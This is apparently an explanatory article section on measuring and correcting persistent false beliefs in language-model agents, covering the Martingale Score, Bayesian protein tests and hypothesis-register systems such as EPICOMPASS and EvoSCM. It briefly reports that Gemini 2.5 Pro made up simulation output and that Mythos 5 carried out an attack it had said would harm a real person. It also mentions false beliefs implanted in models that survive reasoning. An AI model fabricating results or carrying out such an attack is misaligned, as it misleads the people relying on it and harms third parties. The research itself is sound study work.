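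## How can a persistent false belief be detected and corrected?

Researchers can detect a persistent false belief by comparing how much a model's confidence changes with how much the evidence should have changed it. Some measures do this across hundreds of questions without needing the right answers, but they can miss a belief that never changes, so a suspected belief needs its own tests. To correct such beliefs, researchers have built systems that make an agent record its hypotheses and check them against results. Two of these, EvoSCM and EPICOMPASS, made agents' conclusions more accurate. A third, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, has so far been shown only to make agents' reasoning easier to follow.

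### Why changes of belief should be hard to predict

A learner's prior should equal the average of the posteriors it might reach after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. If a learner expects new evidence to make it more confident, it should already be more confident.

Suppose a learner in the beads task is 80 per cent sure that the beads come from the mostly red jar. It expects a red bead with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a red bead would raise its confidence to 94 per cent. A blue bead, with probability 0.32, would lower its confidence to 50 per cent. Its expected confidence after the draw is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80, the same as before, because a fall is less likely than a rise but would be larger.

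He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They recorded a model's belief before and after it reasoned about each of many questions, then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × prior belief + a constant

The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be close to zero for a Bayesian learner. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall, a pattern called belief entrenchment. If it is negative, beliefs tend to move toward the middle.

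The invented figures below show how the score works for two models that start with the same beliefs about four questions.

| Prior | Model A: posterior | Model A: change | Model B: posterior | Model B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The average prior is 0.5, so the four priors differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. To get each model's score, we multiply each difference by the matching change in belief, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.20. Model A's total is 0.05, so its score is 0.25. Model B's total is zero, so its score is zero. Model B changed its beliefs more than Model A did, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the changes from its priors. Four questions would be far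 too few in practice, and the researchers used more than 100 for each set-up.

### What the score found

He, Shirado and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions from two prediction sites, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, under three prompts.

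With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score measures a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If the score stayed constant for ten steps, two forecasts that began 10 points apart would end about 14 points apart, and two opinions with the same starting gap would end about 27 points apart. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely lowered the average score across all set-ups, from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate reduced entrenchment, most clearly on forecasts.

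Higher Martingale Scores were also associated with less accurate forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than this baseline, and those around 0.04 did worse. For paper reviews, the evidence is unclear because one of the study's captions reports the same link, but its list of limitations states that the study did not demonstrate it.

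The study has two limitations as evidence about persistent false beliefs. GPT-4o estimated the belief figures as an outside observer reading each chain of reasoning, so the score may partly measure how persuasive the reasoning was. The researchers also left the search for outside evidence to future work. Their results suggest that models become more confident in a first impression as they reason, but not that models keep that impression when the facts contradict it.

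### When the score misleads

Predictable change can come from errors in measuring beliefs. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60 per cent, but a judge first misreads it as 70 and then reads it correctly. The belief seems to have fallen. Errors like this make high readings tend to fall and low readings tend to rise, so even a perfect Bayesian gets a negative score. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the size of the effect when the errors are independent:

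false score = −(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

If true beliefs typically vary by 20 points and the errors by 10, a perfect Bayesian scores −0.01 ÷ 0.05, or −0.2. Such errors lower the score, so they can't explain the positive scores that He, Shirado and colleagues found. If anything, the errors would have made the entrenchment look smaller than it was.

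Akke and colleagues corrected for the errors by using each belief's reading from one step earlier, because its error is unrelated to those in the next two readings. They then studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the models chose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best protein or the best conditions for a reaction. The corrected scores were negative at every step, indicating that the models overreacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

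The two studies need not conflict. In the first, models reasoned without new facts and drifted towards their existing beliefs. In the second, they received a few measurements and gave them too much weight. The studies also used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it would be wrong to claim that models in general revise their beliefs too little.

A learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly can also get a positive score if it distrusts a reliable source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose a learner is 80 per cent confident of a claim, and such claims are true 80 per cent of the time. A source that always tells the truth is about to report on the claim, but the learner thinks there is an even chance that the source flips a coin. A report in favour would raise the learner's confidence to 92 per cent, and a report against would lower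 it only to 57 per cent. Since 80 per cent of reports will be in favour, its confidence will rise to 85 per cent on average. By the same calculation, a learner that starts at 20 per cent will fall to 15 on average. Neither learner can predict this change, because each is wrong about the source, but an observer who knows the source can. Gemini 3 made this kind of mistake when it distrusted the articles it was shown.

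A positive score does not always mean that reasoning did harm. If a model first assigns a probability of 60 per cent to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time, then moves to 80 per cent after reasoning, the change is predictable, but it corrects a first answer that was too cautious.

The worst weakness here is that a model whose beliefs never change gets a perfect score, because every change is zero and so is the slope. To detect a belief that is stuck, a tester has to know how much it should have changed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of people working with AI, compares each actual change in belief with the change calculated from Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means the change was exactly right, a lower ratio means it was too small, and a higher ratio means it was too large. The software agent whose confidence in the broken button should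 have fallen from 90 to 25 per cent, but fell only to 85, has a ratio of 5 ÷ 65, or 0.08.

### Comparing models with an exact answer

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a test with a known exact answer. They invented worlds with eight kinds of fictional protein and six possible experiments, and put every relevant probability in the prompt. The model chose experiments one at a time, saw the results, and stated how likely each protein was.

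Without a reasoning step, all five models the researchers tested soon went wrong. By the end, each gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. In a smaller example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement should have led to a probability of 97 per cent for one protein and 3 per cent for another. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave them 64 and 36 per cent. With reasoning turned on, it gave the exact answer. Its remaining mistakes in similar examples were mostly arithmetic errors.

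They then made the worlds too complicated to solve by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the output. It gave one protein a probability of 85 per cent, when the true figure was 26 per cent. When told not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later experiment could have raised, although their true probabilities were 16 and 26 per cent. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about one percentage point of the right answer for most of the proteins.

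Reasoning also helped in *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new facts overturn earlier conclusions. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed it. False facts implanted in the same model, however, survived longer reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help a model use evidence it is given more than it helps the model revise beliefs it learned in training.

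The protein test covers only part of the problem. Its prompts included the likelihood of each result under each hypothesis, which left little room for the models to explain a result away. The proteins were also fictional, so the models had no earlier beliefs about them that could resist correction.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent, for example whether the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100 per cent. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in only 10 per cent of cases. A tester who questions a model in only one chat may therefore be measuring a view that the model formed in that chat and will not hold in the next.

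### Testing one suspected belief

The following sequence would help show what kind of belief the agent has when it is 90 per cent sure that the "submit" button is broken.

1. Before showing it any evidence, ask how confident it is, in several different wordings. Then ask how likely each planned piece of evidence would be if the button were broken, and separately how likely it would be if the button worked. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that when models gave the ratio directly, it was often inflated or favoured the wrong side. Get an outside estimate as well, since the model's own likelihoods may be the problem.
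2. Vary the strength of the evidence, starting from the same point each time. "Are you sure?" should leave the agent at 90 per cent. One user's report that the button worked, if three times as likely with a working button, should take it to 75 per cent, and three independent reports to 25. A server log showing that the agent's own last click went through might be 300 times as likely with a working button, and should take it to about 3 per cent.
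3. Show each item alone, as Anthropic did with the results from Mythos 5's tools, and ask which way it points. Then present the same kind of evidence about a button on some other site, where the agent has no history.
4. Ask about the original button in a fresh context, first without the agent's notes and then with them. If the false belief appears only with the notes, editing the notes should remove it.
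5. Give the agent a task in which clicking the button would help and costs almost nothing. The low cost matters, because an agent that sees a small chance of a broken button might sensibly avoid an expensive click.

Each step needs repeating, because two runs of the same model can produce different views. The fourth step matters because old results in the context can steer an agent in ways that instructions don't fix. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, the models stated an intention to explore in 92 per cent of their reasoning but kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tried. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate did not change this. Agents explored more widely when the researchers removed the list of past results and had them learn through a statistical tool instead, but their overall success did not clearly improve.

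| What the agent does | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Its confidence falls about as far as it should, and it clicks the button | Ordinary error |
| Its confidence moves about as far as it should, but the total evidence still favours its belief | Justified confidence |
| Strong evidence barely moves it, and it keeps avoiding the button | Persistent false belief |
| It keeps writing that the button is broken, but clicks it whenever that would help | Stated belief that it does not act on |

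The opposite mismatch between a model's words and actions can also occur. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would harm a real person and then carried it out.

The third step can distinguish two kinds of persistent false belief. If the agent recognises the server log as strong evidence when it sees the log alone, but dismisses it during the task, something in the context is distorting its judgement. If it dismisses the log in both settings, the problem is probably in its weights. Gemini 3, for example, might well have called a 2025 news article fake even in an empty chat. A model can therefore give the same answer in both settings and still be wrong, and only the outside estimate from the first step can show this.

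### Making agents keep track of what they believe

Some remedies are simple. Retrieval removed most confident factual errors in small models, and prompts that Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed from psychology helped reasoning models test their guesses. But neither keeps a long-running agent from losing track of a result it saw hours ago. Three systems from 2026 are meant to prevent this by making the agent write down its hypotheses and revisit them.

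*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an AI agent records each hypothesis in a register with a probability. The agent can change a probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80 per cent or more and refuted only at 20 per cent or less. The register keeps every entry, so a person can see which evidence changed each probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi gave the protocol to an agent running GPT-5.5, which had to explain why a computer model of atomic forces favours certain crystal structures.

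Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that planned its work but had no register, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, most pieces of evidence led straight to an update. This is partly because the protocol supplies a tool for updating beliefs and counts each use of it. They did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions, so their results show a better record of reasoning but not necessarily better reasoning.

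The record shows that the agent did sometimes change its mind. Its confidence in one textbook explanation fell from 50 to 14 per cent, and its confidence in another hypothesis rose from 45 to 83 per cent. But no hypothesis that started above 70 per cent was overturned. Either the agent was confident only when it should have been, or it was too lenient with hypotheses it already favoured. The rules would not necessarily prevent such leniency, because the agent itself decides whether a computed result is trustworthy enough to count. It could explain away an unfavourable result by marking it as insufficient, which would leave its belief unchanged.

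There is direct evidence that the other two systems reach better conclusions. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EPICOMPASS. After every experiment, it labels the result as supporting, contradicting or neutral for each hypothesis so far, and the agent then reassigns its probabilities. The agent drafts four new hypotheses at a time and picks one, and it must review the whole record before giving its final answer.

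In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent keeps several rival causal models, each specifying what affects what and by how much. Each model must predict an experiment's result in advance, and the agent picks the experiments on which the predictions disagree most. When a prediction fails, the agent edits the part of the model responsible, and discards the new version if it no longer fits the earlier results.

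The table compares each system with an ordinary agent that had the same model and the same limit on experiments.

| Task | Model | Ordinary agent | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EPICOMPASS* | | | |
| Finding altered laws of physics | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47% | 61% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38% | 53% |
| | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67% | 72% |
| Finding the law of an enzyme reaction | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% | 79% |
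| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88% | 90% |
| | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69% | 85% |
| *EvoSCM* | | | |
| Working out fictional physical worlds in one attempt | GPT-5.4 | 2% | 38% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 7% | 56% |
| Recovering a whole gene network | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28% | 70% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 77% |

The physics tasks are a reasonable proxy for correcting a false belief, because their laws differ from the real ones, so what the model learned in training can mislead it. Yu, Feng and colleagues also counted the runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence but failed to revise its hypothesis. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, EPICOMPASS cut these from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of 243 runs on the altered laws, a useful reduction that left more than half of the failures.

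Revising beliefs was only one reason for the gains. Yu, Feng and colleagues removed the parts of EPICOMPASS one after another. Removing the belief updates lowered accuracy from 61 to 58 per cent on the altered laws and from 79 to 68 per cent on the enzymes. On the altered laws, accuracy fell most when they removed the choice among several new hypotheses, perhaps because an agent needs to think of a better law before it can give up a false one.

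Zhao and colleagues' comparisons suggest that writing hypotheses down is not enough. They scored GPT-5.5's explanations of the fictional worlds at 52 per cent for the ordinary agent and 75 per cent with EvoSCM. With plain-text hypotheses instead of causal models, EvoSCM's score fell to 48 per cent, slightly below the ordinary agent's. It fell to 47 per cent with randomly chosen experiments and 63 per cent with a single hypothesis instead of several rivals. Letting the agent rewrite its causal models freely lowered the score by only four points. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making hypotheses precise enough to be disproved and choosing experiments likely to disprove them.

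Both systems have been tried only in simulated worlds, where experiments are easy to run and there is a right answer. Neither study started with a belief as deeply held as those that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

### Easier to correct, easier to mislead

A model that gives up false beliefs more readily may also give up true ones more readily. Suppose people object to an agent's conclusions 100 times, and 30 of the objections are right. If the agent accepts them all, it corrects 30 mistakes and abandons 70 true beliefs. If it accepts half of each kind, it corrects 15 mistakes and abandons 35 true beliefs. Making it more or less stubborn in general reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To do better on both counts, it has to tell good evidence from bad. If it accepts 80 per cent of the right objections and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, it corrects 24 mistakes and abandons only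 seven true beliefs.

On the laboratory tasks that Akke and colleagues studied, models already read too much into a few measurements. A developer who had seen only the evidence of entrenchment might train models to respond more strongly to whatever they read, which could make them worse at those tasks. Any remedy therefore needs testing with both true and false corrections, worded alike and equally confident, with separate results for each.

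The three systems have not faced that test, because the experiments in their studies gave genuine results, even if some were noisy. An agent using the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol could follow every rule and still certify a forged result as trustworthy and lower its confidence in a true hypothesis. Once someone discovered the forgery, they could use the register to look up which beliefs it had changed.
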